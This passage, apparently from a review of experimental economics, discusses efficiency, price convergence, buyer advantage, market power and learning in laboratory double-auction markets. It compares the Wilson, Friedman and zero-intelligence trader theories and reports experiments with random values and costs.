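The improvement after the first day is large, at 16 to 18 percentage points. The levels are less informative because each bid or ask counts as a separate observation, which gives days with many quotes but few trades more weight than days when people agree quickly. The average market was therefore probably more efficient than these figures imply.

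Efficiency depended heavily on what traders could see. Around 20 of the markets had a first day with an efficiency below 60% and few or no trades. Most of these were Black Box markets, where traders see nothing and many fail to trade at all on the first day. Nearly 46% of the Black Box observations came from days with an efficiency below 60%. In Smith's tests, where everyone heard every quote, the visible problem was usually that the wrong people traded.

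The best forecasting method that Asikis and Nax tried was a machine-learning model that combines many small decision trees. Its median error was 16.8% on the first day, before any trade, and 6.6% on later days, once a trade had taken place. A much simpler forecast that did not use bids or asks did almost as well, with errors of 17.3% and 6.8%. It used only the median efficiency of comparable market days, grouped by what traders could see, how prices were set and how much trading had already happened.

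The researchers also gave the tree model only the quotes, and its error on the first day before any trade rose from 16.8% to 31.6%. Knowing whether the traders can see each other and whether they have traded before is more useful for predicting a market's efficiency than knowing what they are bidding.

Equilibrium prices were easier to predict. The most recent transaction price typically missed the equilibrium price by 10.9% on the first day and 6.2% on later days. A linear model using bids and asks reduced these errors to 6.1% and 4.8%. The 4.8% is only slightly better than the error of about 5% from always guessing the average equilibrium price in other markets of the same experimental type. That guess worked well because the experimenters had used similar values and costs within each type. Its error rose to 7.8% for a type of market that was absent from the training data.

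### The early advantage of buyers

Prices in the 104 markets typically started below equilibrium, which favoured buyers. Ikica and colleagues attribute this partly to buyers bargaining more aggressively than sellers at first. Asikis and Nax found the same bias when they calculated how much to adjust the latest price to predict the equilibrium price. The best adjustment was upwards in every condition, by 2 to 4% when traders could see at least some quotes and by 5 to 8% in Black Box markets.

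Smith's ten tests are weaker evidence for this pattern. Average prices on the first day were at least 20 cents below equilibrium in five of them, but in four of those five (tests 6, 7, 9 and 10) the sellers had more to gain than the buyers at equilibrium. Smith's explanation for test 7 would therefore predict low prices in those four tests even if people bargained equally hard as buyers and as sellers. The fifth, test 1, had symmetrical supply and demand schedules.

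Kimbrough and Smyth's experiment allows a cleaner comparison because two of its conditions are mirror images. Four buyers and four sellers each traded several units. Every unit was worth $17.70 to a buyer and cost a seller $15.40, and each trader also earned a commission of $0.25 per trade. In one condition, buyers wanted 16 units and sellers had only 11, so competition among buyers should have driven the price up to $17.70. In the other, sellers had 16 units and buyers wanted only 11, so the price should have fallen to $15.40. If people were equally good at buying and selling, prices would start equally far from equilibrium in the two conditions.

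Allowing for drift within each day, the researchers estimated that first-day prices were $1.43 too low when units were scarce but only $0.23 too high when they were plentiful. With scarce units, the estimated price began below the midpoint between value and cost, although everything in the design favoured sellers. The gap did not close until the fifth day. Each condition had only four sessions, but the asymmetry is consistent with results from the much larger set of markets run by Ikica and colleagues.

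It is still unclear why buyers do better at first. Most students have far more practice at buying than at selling, which might make them tougher buyers, but neither experiment isolates this cause. Some differences between the two sides also remain after prices settle. *The Competitive Market Paradox* (Gjerstad, 2006) found that buyers and sellers often performed very differently even when prices varied little and the market was close to full efficiency.

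### Market power and complete information

Kimbrough and Smyth designed their experiment mainly to find conditions under which repeated double auctions fail. In earlier experiments, Smith had told traders everyone's values and costs, in markets where one side would earn almost nothing at equilibrium. Prices did not reliably converge, perhaps because sellers who knew how much the buyers would gain held out for a fairer share. Kimbrough and Smyth suspected that market power was a more serious obstacle to convergence. A trader has market power if they can profitably move the price by holding back units.

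To create market power, the experimenters changed only the size of the surplus or shortage. When buyers want 16 units and sellers have 11, a buyer who holds back all four of their units still leaves demand at 12, above supply, so the equilibrium price does not move. If sellers have 15 units instead, a buyer who holds back two reduces demand to 14, below supply, and the equilibrium price falls from $17.70 to $15.40. That buyer could earn $5.10 on two units, including commissions, instead of $1.00 on four. Sellers can respond by holding back units of their own, so the tactic is profitable only if they don't.

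| Condition | What traders knew | Average price gap on day 5 | Efficiency, all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of 5 units | All values and costs | +$0.06 | 98.6% |
| Shortage of 1 unit | All values and costs | −$0.90 | 91.3% |
| Surplus of 5 units | All values and costs | +$0.04 | 89.1% |
| Surplus of 1 unit | All values and costs | +$0.21 | 90.7% |
| Shortage of 1 unit | Only their own | −$1.80 | 89.7% |

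Prices converged even with complete information. With a surplus or shortage of five units, they were within a few cents of equilibrium by the fifth day. The 89.1% efficiency in the third row is low mainly because one group made no trades on its second day. Excluding that day, efficiency was 94%.

Market power prevented convergence, whether or not traders knew each other's values. With private values and a shortage of one unit, all 269 trades took place below the equilibrium price. In two of the four groups, prices fell to the sellers' cost, as if there had been a surplus.

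The mechanism is uncertain, however. Kimbrough and Smyth looked for individual buyers or sellers who deliberately held back units and found little sign of them. The experiment shows that a narrow margin between supply and demand can keep prices away from equilibrium for five days, but the traders may have produced those prices by bargaining over how to divide the gains rather than by deliberately withholding units.

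Inoua and Smith report that the usual convergence occurs when traders cannot resell what they buy, but that allowing resale destroys this stability.

### What traders learn from one day to the next

Most of the improvement in these markets could come from traders simply remembering the previous day's prices. Suppose each trader in Smith's first test remembers that units sold for about $2.00 yesterday and refuses anything much worse today. Prices will bunch around $2.00, and buyers with values well below that price and sellers with costs well above it will find no one to trade with. Volatility will fall and efficiency will rise, even though no one has become a better trader or understands supply and demand. This works because the experimenter restores the same equilibrium each day.

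When Smith changed the cards after several days, what traders had learned on earlier days became much less useful. The graduate students in test 5 had been trading within about 2 cents of their average price. Smith then raised the buyers' values, which moved the equilibrium from about $3.12 to $3.45. The next day, the spread around the mean rose to about 23 cents, and two sellers made sales even though their costs were above the equilibrium price both before and after the change. Any general skill the students had acquired at finding equilibrium did not carry over to the new cards. By the second day after the change, alpha had halved and no extra-marginal trader made a contract.

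The average price rose to $3.68, well above the new equilibrium, so memory of old prices does not fully explain the traders' mistakes. Traders who clung to $3.12 would have kept prices below the equilibrium. The buyers apparently overreacted to their new, higher values. When Smith reduced demand instead, in test 6, prices fell promptly and did not overshoot.

Kimbrough and Smyth made a more drastic change in four sessions, turning a shortage into a surplus or the reverse after five days. Prices moved quickly from one extreme to the other in the two sessions without market power, but hardly moved in the two with it. Traders in those last two sessions kept roughly their earlier division of gains, even though the equilibrium had switched to the other side's limit. With one session for each kind of switch, these results can only suggest that remembered prices persist where competition is too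 weak to change them.

Traders in the Black Box markets saw no public prices and knew only their own quotes, whether they had traded, and at what price. Efficiency was lower in these markets, but they were among the 104 in which Ikica and colleagues observed convergence. That convergence is hard to explain if traders simply remember yesterday's public prices. Personal experience can apparently replace some of the missing information. A buyer whose bid of $1.50 failed all day has a reason to start higher the next day, even without knowing what anyone else paid.

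Traders can also learn whether to enter a market. In a separate pilot test, Smith made sellers decide each morning whether to produce, and those who produced but failed to sell lost their full cost. A seller with a cost of $4.50 sold at a loss on the first day and stayed out on the second. Sellers offered 13 units on the first day, 15 on the second and 12 on each of the last two. Prices approached equilibrium more slowly than in most of the other tests because sellers who had already paid for production were under pressure to accept low bids.

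Even when transaction prices converge, traders may not bid and ask near the equilibrium price. In test 10, Smith tape-recorded all the quotes, including those that nobody accepted. The range of bids and offers narrowed during roughly the first eight trades of the first day, then stayed about as wide until the end of the third day. Transaction prices kept converging within that range. Traders continued to call out very low bids and very high offers, but they became much more selective about what they accepted.

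## Theories of trading within a single day

On the first day of a market, traders know only their own values or costs and have no earlier days to learn from. Yet prices in Smith's first test averaged $1.80 on the first day, within 10% of the equilibrium price. Economists have three main theories of how traders get so close to equilibrium. In one, traders work out what everyone else's behaviour reveals. In another, they form beliefs about future prices but ignore their own influence on those prices. In the third, they bid at random, except that they avoid losses.

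Anufriev and colleagues point out that all three theories are broadly consistent with high efficiency, so efficiency alone cannot distinguish between them. Their predictions differ on who trades first, how one price change relates to the next, and which kind of surplus traders lose. Economists have since used these differences to test the theories on human data.

### Strategic traders who wait

Wilson's *On Equilibria of Bid-Ask Markets* (1984) extended a theory of bargaining between one buyer and one seller to a whole market. (Later authors usually date the model to 1987, when it appeared in a book.) In two-person bargaining, an early and generous offer reveals that the person making it has a lot to gain, so both sides have a reason to delay. The earlier theory assumed that an interest rate made delay costly. Wilson removed the interest rate because, with several buyers and sellers, the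 fear of losing a trade to a rival is enough to make people hurry.

Each trader in the model has one unit to buy or sell. Everyone knows the probability distribution of values and costs, sees every quote, and knows how a trader with any given value or cost would behave. They do not know which value or cost each person has. Trading then proceeds in five steps:

1. At first nobody makes a serious offer, meaning one that somebody might accept. A seller who did so immediately would appear to have an extremely low cost, and buyers would hold out for a better price.
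2. As time passes in silence, traders rule out the highest values and the lowest costs.
3. The trader with the most to gain eventually makes a serious offer. The others can infer this person's value or cost exactly from the timing.
4. Someone may accept at once. If nobody does, the trader keeps improving the offer. A seller, for example, lowers the ask continuously until a buyer accepts or the ask reaches the seller's cost as the market closes.
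5. The two traders leave, the others update their beliefs, and the waiting starts again with the time that remains.

In step 4, each buyer watching the ask fall has to decide when to accept. Waiting lowers the price, but a rival may accept first. Let *A* be the ask at which a buyer with value *v* accepts, and let *K* be the average price this buyer would expect to pay after losing the unit to a rival with a similar value (counting a failure to trade as paying *v*). Wilson's condition for the buyer's best choice is

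d*A*/d*v* = *h* × (*K* − *A*)

Here *h* is the probability density of the highest rival value at *v*, given that no rival has a value above *v*. If *n* buyers have independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then *h* = (*n* − 1)/*v*. With many buyers *h* is large, so the gap between *K* and *A* must be small. Each buyer then accepts an ask close to the price they would expect to pay later. Wilson hoped that this competitive pressure would make large markets trade quickly near the competitive price, but left the proof for future work.

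The model predicts that people trade in the efficient order. In the earlier five-pair example, the buyer with value 100 and the seller with cost 30 trade first. The buyer with value 50 and the seller with cost 66 are last in line and can never displace anyone. This exact order depends partly on a tie-breaking rule. When several buyers want to accept the same ask, the one with the highest value gets the unit. Wilson called this rule "admittedly impractical", and in a real market nobody could check whose value was highest.

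Some surplus can still be lost because the silence in step 1 may last until the market closes. This happens when the remaining traders have so little to gain that none makes a serious offer. Any loss is therefore small, and losses are unlikely when there are many traders.

According to Anufriev and colleagues, the model implies that successive price changes have no predictable pattern, so their autocorrelation is zero. The intuition is that strategic traders would act on any pattern they could foresee. For example, if everyone expected the next price to be higher, buyers would try to trade sooner, while sellers would wait.

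Wilson checked only some of the conditions that an equilibrium must satisfy and warned that the construction might fail. The model also does not fully explain what happens when only one buyer or one seller remains. A more basic problem is that the model's traders know far more than Smith's students did.

### Traders who treat the market like the weather

In 1991 the economist Daniel Friedman proposed a model in which traders treat the market as a "game against nature" and do not think about each other's strategies. A buyer sees future asks as uncertain events, like tomorrow's weather, and assumes that their own bids will not affect them. The buyer then has to decide when to stop waiting for a better price.

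A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose a buyer believes that each new ask is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 100. When the last ask arrives, a buyer with value 100 will accept anything up to 100, for an average profit of 25. With one more ask to come, the buyer should therefore accept the current ask only if it gives a profit of at least 25, which means a price of 75 or less. Repeating the calculation backwards gives the highest acceptable ask at each stage:

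| Asks still to come | Highest ask accepted with value 100 | Highest ask accepted with value 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.2 | 63.8 |
| 2 | 68.8 | 66.6 |
| 1 | 75.0 | 71.0 |
| 0 | 100.0 | 80.0 |

Both buyers become willing to pay more as the close approaches. The buyer with value 100 will always pay more than the other. Their values differ by 20, but with three asks to come, the most they would pay differs by only 1.4. Both would accept an ask of 60, and chance would decide who accepted first. High-value buyers and low-cost sellers therefore tend to trade early, but the order is less strict than in Wilson's model.

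Friedman's traders also update their beliefs as they see new quotes and trades. Anufriev and colleagues report that the model predicts positive autocorrelation of price changes, as gradual updating would produce. If traders begin by expecting $1.60 in a market with an equilibrium price of $2.00 and close half the gap after each trade, the first four prices will be $1.60, $1.80, $1.90 and $1.95. Prices keep rising on such a day and keep falling on a day that starts too high, so pooling price changes from both kinds of day gives a positive correlation.

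The table also suggests that these traders are more likely to lose surplus through displacement than through missed trades. By the last moments of the day they will accept any price that avoids a loss, so few profitable trades should remain. Earlier in the day, however, traders with mistaken beliefs may trade at prices that let extra-marginal units trade.

### Traders who bid at random

The third theory grew out of a course on program trading that Shyam Sunder taught at Carnegie Mellon University after the 1987 stock market crash. In *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, Sunder (2022) recalls that his students, mostly MBA candidates, first traded by keyboard in a market with six buyers and six sellers. Prices quickly settled near the equilibrium range of $82 to $86. The students then wrote programs to trade for them, and prices again reached this range but were more volatile.

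The students wanted to compete against a program by their teacher, Sunder, so he and Dhananjay Gode wrote a one-line strategy. Twelve copies of it captured about 99% of the available surplus, almost the same share as the students had. Gode and Sunder spent months checking their software for mistakes and found many bugs, but fixing them did not change the result.

They called the programs zero-intelligence traders. In the version that Anufriev and colleagues use as a benchmark, the market works as follows:

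1. The computer picks a trader at random from everyone who still has a unit to trade.
2. A buyer bids a random price between the lowest allowed bid and the unit's value. A seller asks a random price between the unit's cost and the highest allowed ask. All prices in the range are equally likely.
3. The new quote replaces the trader's previous one. If it crosses the best quote on the other side, the two traders make a deal at the price of the earlier quote.
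4. The computer repeats these steps a fixed number of times.

The programs have no memory and do not learn or try to make a profit. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes the design of the comparison that Gode and Sunder published in 1993. Each market had 12 traders and allowed prices from 1 to 200. Graduate business students traded for four minutes at a time and the programs for 30 seconds, under five sets of values and costs. To isolate the effect of the rule against losses, Gode and Sunder also ran "unconstrained" programs that could quote any price from 1 to 200, even at a loss.

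| Traders | Allocative efficiency | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Close to 99% | Converged rapidly to equilibrium |
| Random, no losses allowed | Close to 99% | More volatile, but ended near equilibrium |
| Random, unconstrained | No more than about 90% | Did not converge |

The unconstrained programs' 90% efficiency depends on the values and costs that the experimenters chose. These programs ignore their values and costs, so every unit will trade given enough time. In the five-pair market, this would give a surplus of 187 out of a possible 203, an efficiency of 92%. In Smith's first market, where total values equal total costs, the efficiency would be zero.

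### Why random traders often trade in a sensible order

The no-loss rule makes high-value buyers more likely to trade early, even though the computer picks all the traders equally often. Suppose the lowest ask is *A*, a buyer has value *V*, and the lowest allowed bid is *s*. The buyer's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere from *s* to *V*, and it leads to a trade if it lands at or above *A*. The probability of accepting the ask is therefore

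(*V* − *A*) / (*V* − *s*)

This probability rises with *V*. In the five-pair market, if *s* is zero and the lowest ask is 60, the numbers are:

| Buyer's value | Chance of accepting when picked | Chance of being the buyer who takes this ask |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 29% |
| 93 | 35% | 26% |
| 92 | 35% | 26% |
| 81 | 26% | 19% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% |

Four equally likely intra-marginal buyers would each have a 25% chance of trading next, so an ask of 60 creates only a mild tendency towards the efficient order. The tendency is much stronger at high prices. At an ask of 80, the buyer with value 81 has less than a 3% chance of being the one who accepts. The same reasoning applies to sellers, since those with low costs are more likely to make an ask that meets the best bid.

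This tendency also narrows the range of prices as the day goes on. When the five-pair market opens, trades can occur at any price from 30 to 100. After the three best pairs have left, only prices from 55 to 81 are possible. In a simulation with 20 buyers, 20 sellers and an equilibrium price of 500, Sunder and Tan found that the prices of early trades were typically about 100 away from equilibrium, while those of the last trades of the day were 40 to 60 away.

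However, the programs have no memory, so the narrowing starts again each morning and their tenth day is no better on average than their first. Random trading therefore cannot explain why volatility fell across Smith's trading days. Ladley notes a similar contrast in Gode and Sunder's experiment, where the spread of traders' profits around their equilibrium levels fell slightly from day to day in the human markets but not in the random ones.

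The random-trader model predicts that price changes within a day are negatively autocorrelated. Independent draws from a fixed distribution would give an autocorrelation of −0.5. Random traders' prices fluctuate in much the same way, though not exactly, because the range of possible prices changes after every trade.

How random traders lose surplus depends on how long they have to trade. Consider one buyer with value 1 and one seller with cost 0, each quoting a random price between 0 and 1. In a single round, the bid has a 50% chance of reaching the ask, so expected efficiency is 50%. If they draw new prices each round, the chance that they have not traded halves every time and is about 0.1% after ten rounds. With plenty of time, random traders miss almost no profitable trades. The remaining loss comes from displacement, which accounts for the whole 3.2% shortfall in Sunder and Tan's basic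 simulation.

### How market rules limit displacement

Gode and Sunder concluded that the high efficiency of double auctions comes mainly from their rules. A simpler auction illustrates part of their argument. Suppose a seller with zero cost has one unit. One buyer values it at 1, and a very large number of other buyers value it at β, which is between 0 and 1. Each buyer bids at random up to their own value, and the highest bidder wins.

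With so many low-value buyers, their highest bid will almost equal β. The buyer with value 1 loses whenever their own bid is below β, which happens with probability β. Each time this happens, the market loses 1 − β of surplus. The expected loss is therefore β(1 − β), which is never more than 0.25, so expected efficiency is at least 75%. Buyers with very low values would waste a lot of surplus by winning, but they rarely win. The others win often only if their value is close to 1, so little surplus is lost when they do. Efficiency stays this high even though no bidder weighs profit against the chance of winning.

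This result depends on higher bids taking priority over lower ones and on bidders having to honour their bids. Sunder explains that without these rules, units would go to random buyers and expected efficiency could be close to zero. Letting sellers post asks as well raises the minimum expected efficiency from 75% to 81%, provided the market collects everyone's quotes before each trade. Trading as soon as any bid and ask cross reveals prices sooner but is less efficient, because a low-value buyer may get the unit before a high-value buyer has bid.

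Market rules can also affect volatility. Ladley describes simulations by Tim Bollerslev and Ian Domowitz in which prices became less volatile as the market's list of unaccepted quotes grew from one to six. The stored quotes reduced volatility because they gave the market a kind of memory that the random traders lacked.

### Asymmetric markets and volatile prices

Efficient trading does not guarantee an equilibrium price. Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that random traders' average price can differ significantly from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric, by an amount that can be predicted from probability theory. This led Cliff to design a trader that adapts its prices.

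In Smith's fourth test, for example, every seller's cost equalled the equilibrium price of $3.10. Random sellers would ask anything from $3.10 up to the highest allowed price, so no trade would take place below $3.10 and the average price would stay above equilibrium however many days the market ran. Smith's students did reach $3.10 once they had cash incentives, but such incentives would make no difference to random traders.

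Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that random traders' prices do not converge even in a standard market. The median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. The human data came from periods 6 to 15, after people had at least five periods to learn, so the gap does not measure how the two would differ on a first day.

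The disagreement is partly about what convergence means. Gode and Sunder could cite prices that ended each day near equilibrium. Gjerstad and Shachat do not count this as convergence if prices swing widely all day and again the next morning. By that standard, Smith's human markets converged, but markets of random traders do not.

### Is avoiding losses a market rule?

Gjerstad and Shachat also criticize the no-loss rule itself, which Gode and Sunder treated as a budget constraint that the market imposes on traders. An exchange has a reason to stop people from bidding more money than they have, but not to stop a buyer with $100 from bidding $90 for something they value at $80. It also cannot do so, because it does not know the buyer's value.

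The budget interpretation works even less well when buyers want several units. If the budget were the total value of all the units, a buyer could pay far more for the first one than it is worth without breaking the rule. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the no-loss rule describes the trader's own rationality. If they are right, the difference between the constrained and unconstrained programs shows how much behaviour matters.

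Laboratory practice mostly supports them. Smith did forbid trades at a loss, but he could do this only because the experimenter had assigned the values and costs. People usually avoid losses without being forced to, as in the experiments of Anufriev and colleagues, where the software did not enforce the rule.

Sunder and Tan simulated traders who avoid losses less reliably. With 10% noise in the no-loss rule, a buyer's highest possible bid varied randomly by up to 10% either side of the unit's value, and a seller's lowest possible ask varied in the same way. Sunder and Tan also added noise to price priority, so that a worse quote sometimes replaced a better one, and to matching, so that some trades took place when the bid was below the ask and others failed when the bid reached it.

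| Rule with noise | Efficiency with 10% noise | Efficiency with 20% noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Price priority | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| Matching | 93.8% | 91.0% |
| No-loss rule | 94.2% | 85.4% |
| All three | 90.9% | 73.5% |

At the higher noise level, errors in the no-loss rule reduced efficiency about twice as much as errors in matching. Errors in price priority had little effect. This does not contradict the earlier argument that price priority is important, because a slightly unreliable rule is very different from no rule. The results suggest that high efficiency depends both on the market's rules and on traders who can recognise a loss.

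### The defenders' reply

Sunder replies to such criticism that avoiding losses is an extremely weak form of self-interest, hardly different from the requirement to pay for what one buys. Textbook theory derives market equilibrium by assuming that people maximise their gains, while psychologists find that people often fail to do so. The simulations show how the theory's prediction and the psychologists' finding can both be right, since a market can capture nearly all the surplus without anyone maximising. Sunder adds that the programs were meant as a tool for studying markets, not as an accurate model of human traders.

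Part of the criticism still holds despite this defence, because Sunder's own analysis of market rules assumes that traders have the judgement to avoid losses. The simulations provide good support for the narrower claim that such traders need no further skill to achieve high efficiency in a standard double auction, but not for the stronger claim that rules alone are enough.

Sunder also suggests using competitive equilibrium to describe where a market ends up and random trading to describe the early part of the process. Experiments with price ceilings and floors fit this division. In standard theory, a ceiling above the equilibrium price should make no difference, but in human markets it does. According to Ladley, random traders reproduced five of seven such effects of ceilings and floors. The controls did not affect human prices when experimenters introduced them after the market had settled,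 as one would expect if people begin with little idea of the right price and then learn it.

### Predictions of the three theories

The entries for Friedman's model on trading order and lost surplus follow from the simplified example above. The entries for random traders are for the case where the traders have plenty of time.

| Theory | Order of trades | Autocorrelation of price changes | Main kind of surplus lost |
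|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting game (Wilson) | Exactly the efficient order | Zero | Missed trades with small gains |
| Game against nature (Friedman) | Loosely efficient | Positive | Displacement |
| Random bids without losses (Gode and Sunder) | Loosely efficient | Negative | Displacement |

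## Experiments with new values and costs each day

When traders have the same values and costs every day, the previous day's price is an excellent guide to the current day's. New values and costs each day remove that guide, so if efficiency still rises over several days, traders must have learned something more general than a price.

The previous round's price can be of little use for predicting the next when values and costs shift randomly, as in the one-unit market of Anufriev and colleagues. The equilibrium midpoint there changes by 17 cents on average from one round to the next. A trader who always expected the unshifted midpoint of 60.5 cents would be wrong by only 13 cents on average.

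When values change each day, remembering one particular price no longer helps people. After several rounds, though, they can still learn roughly where prices usually lie, which is useful even if they cannot predict today's price.

New values also give economists more data on how prices form, because they make each day closer to a separate first day. If the values stay the same, the days are stages of a single process. Friedman and Cason (1997), in *Price Formation in Single Call Markets*, used new values for this reason in a call market, which collects everyone's bids and asks and then clears them together.

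### Random values with fixed roles

Cason and Friedman had already studied double auctions of this kind in *Price Formation in Double Auction Markets* (1996), using 14 laboratory experiments with random values and costs to test the three theories of trading within a day. Each person was either a buyer or a seller throughout, and there were so few traders that a typical day had only two or three trades. Sherstyuk, Phankitnirundorn and Roberts (2020) note in *Randomized Double Auctions* that efficiency was nevertheless high.

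Between 56% and 68% of the lost surplus came from extra-marginal units that traded. The rest came from profitable trades that never happened.

Random draws may help explain why displacement was so important, because they can leave many traders extra-marginal. Suppose an experimenter draws the values of *n* buyers and the costs of *n* sellers from the same distribution, and each person can trade one unit. The efficient allocation gives the *n* units to the people with the *n* highest of the 2*n* numbers. Buyers in that group and sellers outside it trade, and each person has a 50% chance of being one of them. On average, half of the traders are therefore extra-marginal. In the one-unit market of Anufriev and colleagues, only two of the ten are.

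### Two experiments at Simon Fraser University

Anufriev and colleagues used two paid experiments to test a model of learning traders. Both took place online in 2021 through Simon Fraser University in Canada. Each person could trade three units in one experiment and only one in the other. Each experiment had three sessions of ten people, none of whom had taken part in this type of experiment before. After two practice rounds, five people bought and five sold for five paid rounds, then they switched roles for another five. Participants kept their trading profits and earned $18 on average, including a $7 fee for showing up.

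Drawing completely new values for each round would have changed the possible gains from trade. As a compromise, the researchers used the random shifts and also reshuffled the values and costs among the participants. A buyer with the highest value in one round might have the lowest in the next, although the shapes of the supply and demand schedules never changed.

In the three-unit market, before any shift, the buyers' 15 values run from 150 down to 108 cents in steps of 3. The sellers' 15 costs run from 50 up to 120 cents in steps of 5. Theory predicts 13 trades at a price between 110 and 114, with a total surplus of 676 cents.

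| | Three units each | One unit each |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a round | 90 seconds | 75 seconds |
| Equilibrium quantity | 13 | 4 |
| Average number of trades | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| Average number of offers | 40 | 24 |
| Average efficiency | 70.2% | 81.1% |
| Highest efficiency possible with that many trades | 83% | 93% |
| Average share of loss from extra-marginal trades | 6% | 29% |

The second-to-last row shows what the participants could have achieved if they had traded only the highest-value and lowest-cost units. The low number of trades alone accounts for at least 17 of the 30 percentage points of efficiency lost in the three-unit market, and at least 7 of the 19 lost in the one-unit market.

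The 11-point difference in efficiency between the two experiments is uncertain. The standard errors are 2.3 points for the three-unit market and 5.5 for the one-unit market, so the difference is only about 1.8 standard errors. The shortage of trades in the three-unit market is much more certain. That market averaged 7.7 trades, with a standard error of 0.34, and the prediction was 13.

### Why most of the loss was missed trade

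Prices that were too low or too high cannot explain most of the missing trades. The average price in the three-unit market was 106 cents, slightly below the equilibrium range. At that price, all 15 of the buyers' units and 12 of the sellers' units could have traded at a profit. Four or five of these trades did not happen in a typical round.

Anufriev and colleagues suggest that people with several units may be satisfied with their first trades and leave the rest untraded. Later units are worth less to a buyer and cost a seller more, so the gain from further bargaining shrinks with every trade.

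People may also have run out of time. Completing 13 trades in 90 seconds required a trade every 7 seconds, compared with every 19 seconds in the one-unit market. Participants made about five offers for each trade. At that rate, 13 trades would have taken 68 offers, but the average round had only 40. The experiments cannot separate this explanation from satisfaction with early trades, because the market with more units per person also allowed less time per trade.

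Extra-marginal trades account for a low share of the loss partly because of the schedules the researchers chose. The three-unit market has only four extra-marginal units, with values of 111 and 108 and costs of 115 and 120, all close to the equilibrium price. At a bookkeeping price of 112, trading all four would lose 1 + 4 + 3 + 8 = 16 cents, while the average loss was about 201 cents. Efficiency would have been 98% even if everyone had traded every unit. Each extra-marginal unit is also its owner's third, so the owner must trade two better units first.

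The same calculation for the one-unit market also gives a maximum of 16 cents, but the average loss there was only 38 cents, so extra-marginal trading could account for a much larger share of the loss.

Some of the losses attributed to untraded intra-marginal units are really mistakes about who trades. Suppose one buyer quickly buys three units, the last of which is worth 120, while another buyer never gets a unit worth 147. Both units are intra-marginal, so the 27 cents lost count as missed trade, although one buyer has in effect displaced another. This kind of loss probably explains much of the gap between the 83% efficiency that was possible with 7.7 trades and the 70% that people achieved.

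The lost surplus was split more evenly in classroom markets. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence of General Economic Principles of Bargaining and Trade*, analysed 5,809 markets that teachers ran on MobLab, an online platform for economics classes. Average efficiency was 81.5%, and 47% of the lost surplus came from extra-marginal trades. The platform's default market, which teachers used in 36% of cases, has the same values and costs as the three-unit market at Simon Fraser.

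The contrast with the 6% share at Simon Fraser has at least two possible causes. Many teachers chose other schedules, which may have allowed larger losses from extra-marginal trades. Most of the students also had no money at stake, and Anufriev and colleagues point out that these students often bought above their value or sold below their cost. A seller willing to take a loss can displace a lower-cost seller at any price.

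The classroom markets still had too little trade more often than too much, and Lin and colleagues found that this persisted after three trading days. Missed trade is therefore common in both sets of markets. The split between missed trade and displacement depends so heavily on the schedules and incentives that no single percentage describes human traders in general.

### Markets where anyone can buy or sell

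Sherstyuk and colleagues changed market conditions far more. Their participants were like farmers who might have grain to sell one year and need to buy it the next. All traders had the same values, which didn't change from day to day. A trader's first unit was worth 275 experimental dollars, the second 225, and so on down to 25 for the sixth, with further units worth nothing. Each person's starting supply was the sum of two random whole numbers from 0 to 5. One number was the same for everyone, like the weather across a region, and the other was drawn separately for each person.

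In one example, 12 traders begin the day with a total of 48 units. In equilibrium everyone ends up with four, so a person with six units sells two and a person with one unit buys three. The fourth unit is worth 125 and the fifth 75, and any price between these is an equilibrium price. Nine trades are enough to produce the maximum surplus of 850 experimental dollars. The next day the total is only 27 units, and the equilibrium price rises to 175. One trader who had five units on the first day, and should have sold one, now has none and needs to buy.

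Each trading day lasted two minutes. Participants had three practice days, followed by ten or twenty paid ones. They could buy a unit and resell it on the same day, which most double-auction experiments forbid.

In some sessions the researchers gave people more predictable roles without changing the total supply. They sorted each day's random supplies and gave the lower half to one group of traders and the upper half to the other. People in the low-supply group usually needed to buy and those in the high-supply group to sell, though no rule required them to.

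| Roles and experience | Days | Average efficiency | Efficiency weighted by available surplus | Trades that reduced total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing roles, inexperienced | 1–10 | 65% | 70% | 14.6% |
| Changing roles, inexperienced | 11–20 | 78% | 89% | 7.6% |
| Changing roles, experienced | 1–10 | 99% | 99% | 2.8% |
| Predictable roles, inexperienced | 1–10 | 85% | 84% | 11.8% |
| Predictable roles, experienced | 1–10 | 88% | 95% | 5.7% |

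The weighted figures count days with more available surplus more heavily. Available surplus averaged only about 46 experimental dollars on days when it was at most 100. If someone with five units sells one they value at 75 to a person who values it at 25, the trade destroys 50 experimental dollars of surplus. On a day with 46 available, this mistake could turn 100% efficiency into about −9%. On days with a positive equilibrium price and normal gains, the average available surplus was 617, so the same mistake would lower efficiency by only 8 percentage points. A few days with little available surplus can therefore pull down the unweighted average.

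The typical market day was more efficient than the averages for inexperienced traders. A third of the 260 market days were fully efficient, and half were at least 90% efficient.

### Losses from re-trading

On average, people made two to three times the minimum number of trades required to capture all the surplus, and a third of the trades left total surplus unchanged. Many people bought and sold on the same day. Such re-trading accounted for 60% of trades among those who already held their equilibrium number of units, compared with 21 to 22% among people who began at least one unit above or below the market average.

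Re-trading did little harm when plenty of surplus was available. On days with a positive equilibrium price and normal gains, efficiency averaged 86% when the number of trades exceeded the largest equilibrium quantity, and 72% when it was within the equilibrium range. But on days with very little to gain, efficiency averaged 77% when the number of trades was within the equilibrium range, and −8% on the 14 days when it was higher.

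Sherstyuk and colleagues suggest that re-trading lets people correct mistakes when real gains remain, but becomes wasteful speculation when none are left. This is plausible, but the researchers did not assign the amount of trading at random. Active traders might complete more useful trades as well as more useless ones, which would also make busy markets look efficient.

People missed profitable trades even though trading was heavy. Those who began well below the market average ended the day 0.37 units short of their equilibrium holding on average, while those who began well above it still had 0.42 units too many. Some individuals instead bought or sold too much. Both types of loss therefore occurred, and the loss from missed trades was larger, as at Simon Fraser. A count of all trades would have hidden this, because units that changed hands several times offset the missed trades in the total.

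### Remembering a price and learning to trade

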